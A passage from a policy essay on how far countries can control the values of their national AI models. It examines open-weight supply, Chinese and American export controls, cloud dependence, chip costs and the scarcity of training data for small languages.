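Most developers distribute their weights through Hugging Face. In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the site open. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who download models need chips to run them. Hugging Face was already an American company, so the sale does not newly expose it to American law.

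But the purchase puts more of the supply chain under one owner. Nvidia designs the dominant chips, and it supplied the base model, the teacher model and the merging partner for the latest SEA-LION. It would now also own the site where its competitors publish their models. If Nvidia removed a model or made it harder to find, the developer could post the same file elsewhere, and organisations that already had a copy would keep it. Nvidia would have the most power over small users, who may not know where else to look or how to check that a copy from an unfamiliar site is genuine.

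### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. One item covers the core technology of large models, which includes their weights, source code and architecture. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains that an exporter would need a licence if a model met any one of three tests:

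- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a mainstream evaluation.

No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have met the first test. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token of text:

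operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses only about 95 billion at a time. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The parameter test covers models of this kind. ChinaTalk lists Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as meeting it.

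The size test would make little difference to most national projects for now. The larger SEA-LION-v4.8 model was built on a base model with 120 billion parameters, about a seventeenth of the threshold. But the test would cover more models over time. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba announced plans in September for models with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. The commerce ministry says it will take outdated technologies off the list as the field advances, but the ministry itself would decide which ones are outdated.

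The ranking test is much harder to predict, partly because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. A model could qualify through its overall performance, skill at one kind of task, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it handles worldwide. A fairly small model might therefore need a licence because many people abroad use it, which is also a reason a ministry might want to build on it.

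The draft would restrict open weights much less than these tests suggest. The commerce ministry told journalists that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls and that open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that these releases could go ahead as soon as the exporter registered them. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a model that meets one of the three tests.

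| How a foreign ministry gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service or app run by the Chinese developer | Outside the controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Weights newly published as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installed on the ministry's own machines under a contract | Export, and the developer needs a licence |

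A ministry that used the developer's online service would face no new obstacle, but it would have the least control. A ministry that wanted a private model installed in its own data centre by the developer would have to wait for the Chinese government's approval. Open publication would be less restricted than private installation, but the developer would still have to go through the state before publishing.

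An automatic licence probably wouldn't stop anyone from publishing, but it would give officials a procedure they could later tighten. That power matters to a republican even if officials never use it. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the ministries have not released all the details of these easier procedures. The commerce ministry has also promised more help with exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted. Members might therefore get Chinese technology more easily than other countries, although openly posted weights would still be available to everyone.

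### What has happened since the draft

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, still described the revision as at the comment stage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, also treated it as a proposal, though its text may predate the deadline. The ministries do not seem to have adopted a final version by 3 December.

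The registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of such an export. It is less clear whether a developer that posts its weights online has to register. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases. ChinaTalk also argues that the exemption for published technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

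Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft, so the proposal did not stop open releases. Alibaba, however, unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson for Bloomberg, reports this as one of several steps Chinese developers took after the proposal. The proposal may have contributed, but Alibaba was apparently closing more of its models months earlier, and a company that wants to earn money from its best model has an obvious reason to keep the weights private.

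Among other Chinese developers, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This may be the most encouraging development for the supply of open weights, because a developer that can remove a dangerous skill has less reason to withhold the whole model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from training is a good compromise but not a perfect one. Removing it could also leave a ministry's security staff with a weaker tool, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models are better at defence, which would lessen that problem.

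### What the United States has done

The American government has not banned open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration's January 2025 export control rule on model weights covered only certain closed models and exempted models with published weights. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

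In the summer of 2026, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. By mid-October the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps, including banning government purchases and supporting American open models.

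Banning American companies from using Kimi would not in itself stop a Salvadoran ministry from downloading it. But the download could be less useful if American cloud companies could no longer host the model and the ministry had no machines of its own to run it.

American companies can also affect the supply without any new law. Anthropic alleges that outsiders have sent Claude huge numbers of requests to copy its abilities through distillation. Zhou reports that in October the company began preventing users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese developers have relied on distillation as heavily as their critics claim, such measures could slow the development of the open models that other countries build on.

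Legal controls on published weights face practical and constitutional limits. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A dominant download site looks like one. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether weights count as speech, but thinks any American licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. If American courts did treat weights as speech, a publisher could challenge an order to withhold them, but a foreign ministry that wanted the weights would still depend on the publisher's willingness to sue.

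### The arithmetic of a halt

Suppose every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow and the frontier kept its present pace. An open model that is four months behind today would be sixteen months behind after a year, because each month of the halt adds a month to the lag:

lag after t months = 4 + t

The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points in early 2026. If the frontier moved by roughly one point a month, a year's halt would widen the gap to about 20 points, nearly as large as the gap between Abu Dhabi's Falcon model and GPT-4 in 2023. At half that rate, the gap would be about 14 points.

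A halt by Chinese developers alone would do much less harm. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days closer to the frontier than Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. If all Chinese releases had stopped that day, Kimi would have been as far behind by late February as Ergo was on 3 December. A ministry could then switch to American models and stay about six months behind the frontier, provided American developers kept publishing at their current distance from it. The ministry's lag would grow by about three months and then stop growing, whereas in a complete halt it would keep growing.

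Cyber defence would suffer first from a cutoff, but what the ministry had already built would still work. A model that translates letters well in December will translate them just as well a year later, and the ministry could continue to fine-tune it on new laws and medical guidance. The base model's inherited defaults would also stop changing, so testers would have more time to find them and wouldn't have to start again with each new version.

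A longer halt would affect ordinary services too. After three years the lag would be 40 months, and patients who used a much better foreign assistant at home might stop consulting the clinic's model, even though the ministry would still have its weights.

### Would every supplier stop at once?

Defenders of open weights can argue that a complete halt to releases is unlikely because developers compete. When rivals stop releasing weights, a company that wants customers to notice it has a reason to release its own. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, for example, ministries could still download models from Z.ai, Moonshot, Google and Mistral.

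This protects the ministry more if the suppliers would stop for separate reasons. To use invented numbers, suppose there are five suppliers, each with a one-in-five chance of closing its models in a given year. If they decide independently, all five will close their models in the same year about once in 3,000 years. If there is also a one-in-twenty yearly chance of an event that makes them all close, the ministry should expect a complete halt about once in twenty years. Adding a sixth supplier that would react to the same event may therefore help less than adding one that would not.

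The most plausible event of that kind is a serious attack with an open model. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, to become strong enough to do real harm. The US and Chinese governments already cite national security as a reason for controls. A disaster could easily lead both to restrict open releases in the same month, even without an agreement.

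Developers outside both countries therefore matter more than their market shares suggest. Mistral publishes from France, although it has attached more restrictive licence terms to some models, according to the essay summarised by daily.dev. Switzerland has released Apertus. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch and published it under Apache 2.0. The model has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion at a time, according to CNAS's index. The project is publicly funded, so the consortium has reasons to publish that do not depend on selling access.

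The ministry could switch to these models, though they would probably be further behind. SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth as many as the largest Chinese training runs. Korea, France and Switzerland could spend more if the larger suppliers withdrew, but a new model would take time to train, and their governments might share the safety concerns that led those suppliers to stop.

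They would also need many chips. The consortium used between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 processors for about 73 days. Chinese developers depend on such hardware too. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to an expert interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The American government could therefore slow the supply of new open models through chip controls, without restricting the publication of weights.

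## What dependence on American chips and clouds leaves a country free to decide

A ministry that never trains a model still needs chips to run one. It can buy machines or rent them from a cloud company, but in most countries the chips are American, and often the cloud company is too. CNAS puts 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, citing Epoch AI's work from June 2025. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the government-backed infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. The true share is probably higher, because some entries, such as a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research, don't list a chip supplier. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI processors at about 80 per cent, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the 2024 cloud market at 65 per cent.

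Stopping a model is different from setting its values. A supplier that shuts down a clinic's machines stops the chatbot from answering but doesn't change the answers it would have given. A country's freedom to choose its models' values therefore depends on which kinds of pressure can change their answers.

### What each kind of pressure can reach

| Kind of pressure | Who can apply it | Can it stop a model from running? | Can it reach what the model says? |
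|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips | American government, chip company | It mainly stops new training and expansion | No |
| Conditions on an export licence | American government | Yes, if the buyer breaks them | In principle, though the current rules concern who uses the chips |
| Cloud acceptable use policy | Cloud company | Yes, by closing the account | Yes, if it forbids a use or a kind of output |
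| Court or sanctions order | American courts and government, through the cloud company | Yes | Not directly, but it can expose what users typed |
| Control of essential software | Mainly Nvidia | Gradually, by withholding updates | No |
| Computing sold together with a model | Model developer | Yes | Yes, because the model brings its developer's values |

Refusing to sell a country chips can still indirectly affect the values of the AI it uses. American controls on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A country in that position has to keep using an older or foreign model, so it keeps someone else's defaults for longer.

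Cloud companies can influence a model's answers more directly. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Many people will think Microsoft decided well, but on Simmons's view that doesn't give a company the right to decide. A cloud company could apply similar terms to a national model if it judged the model's medical advice dangerous. The company could not rewrite the advice itself, but the ministry running the model would have to change it or find another host.

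Dependence on Nvidia's software restricts a country less. Meinhardt and colleagues expect that customers who switch to AMD or Intel chips will have to rewrite a lot of code, which makes Nvidia hard to leave. But the software runs whatever model the customer loads, so Nvidia affects the model's values only if the customer also uses Nvidia's models, as AI Singapore did.

OpenAI for Countries, a programme for foreign governments, combines computing with AI models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships by June 2026, about half of them involving Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They expect Stargate to run only OpenAI's models. Partner governments can have these models adapted to local languages and needs, but they cannot inspect or retrain the underlying systems. Governments that get their computing this way would also get models shaped by OpenAI's values, without anyone having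 to threaten them.

### From country caps to remote access

American export law gives Washington its clearest power over other countries' computing. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 countries and territories that could receive them without one. For many others, officials would normally approve licences up to a national cap. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members and left out Greece, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also controlled exports of closed models' weights, which officials would normally approve for the 18 and refuse elsewhere, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

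In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, formally withdrew it 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that also introduced new chip controls. The bureau filed the interim rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

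The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, that comes to about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The limit is therefore

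12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which is close to the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. The limit is between half and three-quarters of the number of similar chips that trained South Korea's A.X K1.

Another part of the rule affects national models more directly. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries pose a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, unless everyone in the transaction is on a preapproved list. The home countries of SEA-LION, Sahabat-AI and Jais therefore all depend on American permission for new advanced chips.

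In the five countries, companies with an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports. Amazon could therefore fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence and rent the chips to AI Singapore, but a supplier would need a licence to sell AI Singapore the same chips. This gives Singapore a reason to rent from an American cloud, where an acceptable use policy applies. The 2025 rule had an exception for small orders, which by the same calculation would have let each buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year. Holland & Knight report that the new rule removes this exception.

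Neither rule sets conditions on a model's output. The bureau's stated concerns are weapons, spying, cyberattacks and disinformation. But the new rule does treat some uses differently, exempting computing for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to customers. It also takes into account who receives a model. Holland & Knight quote a passage that covers data centres whose customers are "providing SI models to" a Chinese company (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). Read literally, this might cover an open-weight national model that a Chinese company downloads, though the drafters probably had paid arrangements in mind.

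Governments also have to police their own data centres. The bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter chip controls.

The rule may change, so a country that plans a data centre around the current interpretation cannot be sure it will still apply next year. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill in Congress to let it regulate such supply, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to do so. Yet it now claims that its 2023 rules already barred some of these arrangements, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

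### The CLOUD Act and sovereign clouds

American cloud companies remain subject to American law even when their machines are abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal order, wherever they store it. The London think tank Chatham House reports growing concern among American allies, citing a Canadian government paper of November 2025 which warned that foreign legal claims put Canada's control of its data at risk.

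The CLOUD Act could require a provider to disclose a clinic's chat records, though it does not let American authorities alter a model's answers. The woman who is eight weeks pregnant may not ask her question if she fears that disclosure.

Sanctions can cut off a service altogether. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Microsoft and Amazon have since promised European customers that they will go to court to fight any order to suspend services. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the companies are still subject to American law.

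The big American cloud companies also sell "sovereign" versions of their services, which differ in how much control the companies give up. In the simplest, the American company runs the cloud but gives customers extra technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their stored data. In France, local companies run clouds built on American technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, uses Google's, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns all of it, so it gives less protection from American law than the French clouds do.

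For military and other sensitive work, customers can buy a cloud with no connection to the supplier's global network. This should protect a running model from a remote shutdown, although Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

The French arrangement illustrates their finding that such offerings "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A hospital that runs its model on S3NS deals with a French operator under French law, so Google presumably cannot close the hospital's account because it dislikes one of the model's answers. But the hospital has less control over its supply of technology than over its model's values, because the operator still needs Google's software and chips from a supplier.

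The European Commission wants Europe to own more of its computing capacity. In April 2025 it announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and provide secure European clouds for the most critical uses. It has also opened market investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Chatham House. European-owned clouds would reduce Europe's exposure to American courts and cloud contracts, but would do little about American export law as long as they ran on Nvidia chips.

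### An Arabic model trained in California

The first Jais ran on chips from Cerebras, a Californian maker of unusually large AI chips, rather than on Nvidia's. Cerebras worked on the model with G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that owns Inception, the firm behind Jais. The two companies had agreed in 2021 to bring Cerebras machines to the Gulf, but the Jais team trained the model on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer the two companies had installed in Santa Clara, California.

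The chips never left the United States, so the team probably needed no export licence for them. The bureau advised at the time that rented computing was a service outside the export rules. American rules did not yet control model weights either, so the team could take the finished model to Abu Dhabi. It is less clear whether the companies needed any other permission.

American officials took more interest when G42 sought a stake in the chip company Cerebras. A government committee that reviews foreign investment investigated the stake because of concern that G42's links with Chinese firms could give Beijing access to advanced chips. EnterpriseAM reports that the committee cleared the stake after Cerebras converted it into non-voting shares with no influence over the board. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that G42 was no longer on the list of investors by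 December 2025. Yet Emirati organisations provided 86 per cent of Cerebras's revenue that year. Customers that important can bargain hard over price and service, but their spending did not give them a vote in the company's decisions.

If Inception trained its next model in the Emirates, it would face more American control over the chips than it did when training in California. UAE Perspectives' *Cerebras* (2026), a promotional article, says Cerebras chips will account for about 40 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Holland & Knight, those chips would need a licence unless only preapproved organisations were involved. The Emirates would physically hold the machines, which would help if relations with Washington broke down, but it would need Washington's permission to get them.

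None of these permissions concerned the content of Jais's answers. The developers could choose the Arabic text and the sample answers even though the machines were in California, although Cerebras helped develop the model as well as providing the machines. If Jais has foreign leanings, they are more likely to come from its translated training data than from the chips.

### Has anyone used chips to change a model's answers?

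Some American strategists see computing power as a way to influence the rules for AI. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that the country that leads in supplying it will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". She recommends that the United States keep control of the most capable infrastructure and provide its partners with less powerful computing. She also recommends giving them useful applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own. She wants democratic technology to prevail over China's, but she does not propose telling partners what their chatbots should say.

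The known cases of pressure concern hardware and ownership. Dale reports that in May 2025 Malaysia announced that Huawei's Ascend chips would power its national AI system, then quickly withdrew the plan under American pressure. He also reports that the White House supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 because it removed Huawei's influence. There seems to be no public case of a government or chip supplier using access to computing power to make a country change its model's values. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because such a demand would probably come up in private licence talks.

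American foreign aid offers a precedent. Since 1984, Republican administrations have refused family-planning money to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion, even if they use their own funds to do so, and Democratic administrations have lifted the ban. Clinics that want the money have had to change what they tell pregnant women. A future administration could attach a similar condition to chips for a health ministry's data centre. It would be easy to enforce, because an embassy official could ask the ministry's public chatbot about abortion.

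I think critics should therefore claim only that dependence on American chips gives the American government a power it could use to set a national model's values. A republican has reason to object to that power even if it is never used. The dependence doesn't prove that Americans set those values, and Jais is some evidence that they don't.

### Chinese chips as a way out

A country that wants to avoid such conditions could buy Chinese chips, most obviously from Huawei. Dale cites an estimate that Huawei has 75 per cent of the Chinese market, though its share elsewhere is small. Chinese developers are eager to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that Huawei's chips are not yet as good for training large models. They could still be adequate for running a translated leaflet service or a clinic's chatbot.

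The United States also claims some authority over Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The bureau advised companies to check that the supplier had the necessary American authorisations. It can threaten a telecoms company that also needs American equipment, even though it can't remove a Huawei server from Kuala Lumpur. Chinese chips are therefore less independent of Washington than Chinese open-weight models, which a ministry can download without help from Washington or Beijing.

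Saudi Arabia has so far dealt with both the United States and China. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, while Huawei's cloud business supports government services. Chatham House warns that this leaves the country heavily dependent on Chinese infrastructure. But a government with suppliers from two rival powers is harder to threaten than one with a single supplier, provided its engineers can move a model between them. To do that, they need to test the model on both kinds of chip before any dispute begins.

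### Chips already in the building

Chips that a ministry already owns offer better protection, at least for a few years. If the United States refuses an export, the ministry can't get its next order, but it can keep running its current model on the machines it has.

American rules can still apply to chips after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a foreign data centre starts renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs new American authorisation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export. The rule is unlikely to affect a ministry that uses its machines for its own clinics, but a national computing centre that covers its costs by renting out spare capacity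 has to know who its customers are and who owns them.

Adapting a model also needs far less computing than training one from scratch. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, AI Singapore's continued pretraining of its Llama edition took

6 × 8 billion × 200 billion ≈ 10^22 operations

or about a two-hundredth of what SK Telecom's consortium used for A.X K1. At the same efficiency, a hundred of the Korean consortium's chips could do it in four or five days. Fine-tuning on a few thousand local answers would take much less. A ministry with a modest cluster could therefore change its model's answers many times without asking anyone for another chip.

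The ministry would still need spare parts and software updates, and within several years it would have to replace the machines. If its model became popular, it would need more chips much sooner, because every patient's question uses some of the cluster's capacity.

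## Which countries and language communities can build or adapt a model?

Many ministries have neither a small cluster of chips nor engineers to run one. Renting the computing power costs about $35,000 for a modest adaptation and about $14.5 million to train a model like South Korea's from scratch. For many languages, the shortage of text to train on and of people to judge the result is a bigger obstacle than money.

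### What the chips cost

Of the six operations that training takes for each active parameter and token, two are the multiplication and addition that produce the model's prediction, and the other four go into working out how to correct the parameter afterwards. For South Korea's A.X K1, the total is:

6 × 33 billion active parameters × 10 trillion tokens ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

SK Telecom planned to use 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 75 days, according to its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The chips ran more slowly than expected, so after several days the team expanded to 1,536. Using 1,536 chips for all 73 days of pretraining would have taken 2.7 million chip-hours, and the true figure must be close to that because the team expanded early.

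The team's best measured speed was about 302 trillion operations a second per chip, at which training would have taken 1.8 million chip-hours. The remaining third of the chip-hours used probably went to slower early runs, interruptions and the extra work of training on long documents, which the rule leaves out.

Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed an H200 at $5.40 an hour in late November 2026, so a newcomer repeating the run would pay about $14.5 million. (SK Telecom supplied its own chips, and its actual costs are not public.)

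Continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens is about 400 times cheaper:

6 × 8 billion × 100 billion = 4.8 × 10^21 operations

At A.X K1's efficiency, this takes about 6,500 chip-hours and costs $35,000. One server with eight chips could finish in five weeks.

The price of renting AI chips has been rising. CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius raised its rates for some Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent in October, its second increase in three months. Large customers pay less than those who rent by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year contracts for the older H100 at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, while Nebius's hourly customers were paying $4.50 by November. The later increases explain part of that difference, but a ministry that can't commit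 to a year's rental will usually pay more per hour than a company that can.

Newer chips and smaller designs, however, can lower the cost of training. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train A.X K1's successor on 512 B200 chips for about 70 days. At Nebius's price of $8.50 per chip per hour, that would cost $7.3 million, half as much as A.X K1, although the plan for A.X K1 overran. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another Korean model, which uses only 15 billion parameters at a time. Training it on 10 trillion tokens took about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than half as many as A.X K1.

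### The rest of the bill

South Korea's national model programme shows what else a government has to pay for. Dollar figures here are converted at about 1,330 won to the dollar, the rate implied by the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026).

According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), the government planned to spend about $7.5 million on datasets from bodies such as the national archives and the patent office for the teams to share, and to provide broadcast video worth another $15 million. Each team also received $2.1 million to build specialised datasets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

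The table sets these costs beside those of a small adaptation. The staff figures are assumptions.

| Cost | From scratch, at A.X K1's scale | Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for training | $14.5 million | $35,000 |
| Staff (assumed) | $2 million: 50 people for four months | $250,000: five people for a year |
| Data | $2.1 million per team in Korea, plus shared purchases | Depends on how much text exists |
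| Running the model for a year | Depends on the number of users | $47,000 for one H200 at all hours |

The largest cost is chips when building a model and staff when adapting one. The table leaves out trial runs and failures, which can multiply the computing bill.

A popular service costs far more to run than one chip. South Korea has budgeted 250 billion won (about $190 million) a year until 2030 for "AI for All", a separate programme of AI services. That annual budget is about 13 times the estimated price of A.X K1's chips. Money Today's *'AI for All'* (2026) reports that each of the programme's three consortia will get $7.5 million for operating costs.

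Governments also have to test the models they fund. In August 2026 the Korean science ministry combined benchmark scores with the judgements of ten AI experts, 49 professional users and 185 members of the public (Seoul Shinmun, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’*, 2026). *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dropped the startup Motif despite its strong results on global benchmarks. The public testers judged how useful the models were, so they had little say over the models' values.

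The ministry will rent about 1,000 B200s for each of the three remaining teams for six months, at an estimated cost of 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. A government with the money could buy chips instead. The OECD's entry lists 13,000 chips at $1.1 billion, or about $85,000 each. Renting a B200 at Nebius's hourly rate would cost that much after 14 months of constant use, not counting the electricity and staff an owner would also have to pay for.

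### Who has the money

Very few countries can spend on this scale. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures mix plans, contracts and money already spent, so they are better evidence of ambition than of working machines. They cover data centres as well as models. A single cloud project in Abu Dhabi has a budget of $3.54 billion, enough to rent the chips for A.X K1 more than 240 times.

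Projects are spread more evenly than money. CNAS reports that ten countries run nearly 40 per cent of the projects, and that the countries joining its index in 2026 include Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. But 40 per cent of the countries in the index have only one project, and about two-thirds of the world's countries have none that meets CNAS's criteria. Most countries that want a model adapt an existing one, as Uganda has done with Alibaba's Qwen.

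On its smaller budget, the University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative could help its members adapt many models, but not build a large one. It has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, and its public funders are British and Canadian. The university has not disclosed how many chips it will buy. If it spent the whole grant on chips at the Korean price, it would get about 50. At A.X K1's efficiency, those chips could finish the small adaptation in five or six days, but would need six years to train a model like A.X K1. The initiative also needs to pay for storage and networking, and it aims to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year, so its members would have to take turns.

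### When there is too little to read

Most African languages have too little text to train on, and a bigger grant would not solve that. SK Telecom collected 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean web text and had another 9.1 trillion of English, and it still added artificial text written by other models. A language with a thousandth as much text as Korean would have about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly a seventieth of what the small adaptation calls for. Engineers can repeat that text a few times or mix in English, but each repetition helps less, and the English text brings its own assumptions. Solar Open 2 presents its method as a path for "other underserved languages", though its developers began with 20 trillion tokens to choose from.

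The text that does exist may come from a narrow range of sources. Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who have worked on African languages since 2019, trained many of its first translation systems on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines and web pages in more than 300 languages. The source matters less for a translation system, which only needs matching sentences in two languages, than for a chatbot. A chatbot that learned a language mainly from such pages might well pick up the group's opposition to abortion, and a health ministry could adopt it believing that it reflected local views.

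Tokenizers also make models more expensive to adapt and run in small languages. A common kind starts with bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the pairs that occur most often. Frequent English words end up as single tokens. A Khmer letter takes three bytes, and if the tokenizer's designers used little Khmer, many letters and most words stay split into several tokens. At the fivefold increase that AI Singapore accepted for Khmer, the computing for a $35,000 adaptation would cost about $175,000 for the same amount of text. The running costs matter more in the long term, because a clinic would need about five times the computing for every answer. Adding Khmer tokens would help, but the model would then need enough Khmer text to learn what they mean.

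Developers of models for small languages also have few ways to test whether their models work. SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with its rivals on 11 Korean tests. For many African languages, Masakhane's members have had to create the first tests themselves. In 2021 they published MasakhaNER, a set of news articles in ten languages, including Hausa, Luganda and Wolof, in which native speakers had marked the names of people, places and organisations. English had such tests in the 1990s. MasakhaNER can show whether a program recognises these names, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot gives sound advice, for example to a pregnant woman.

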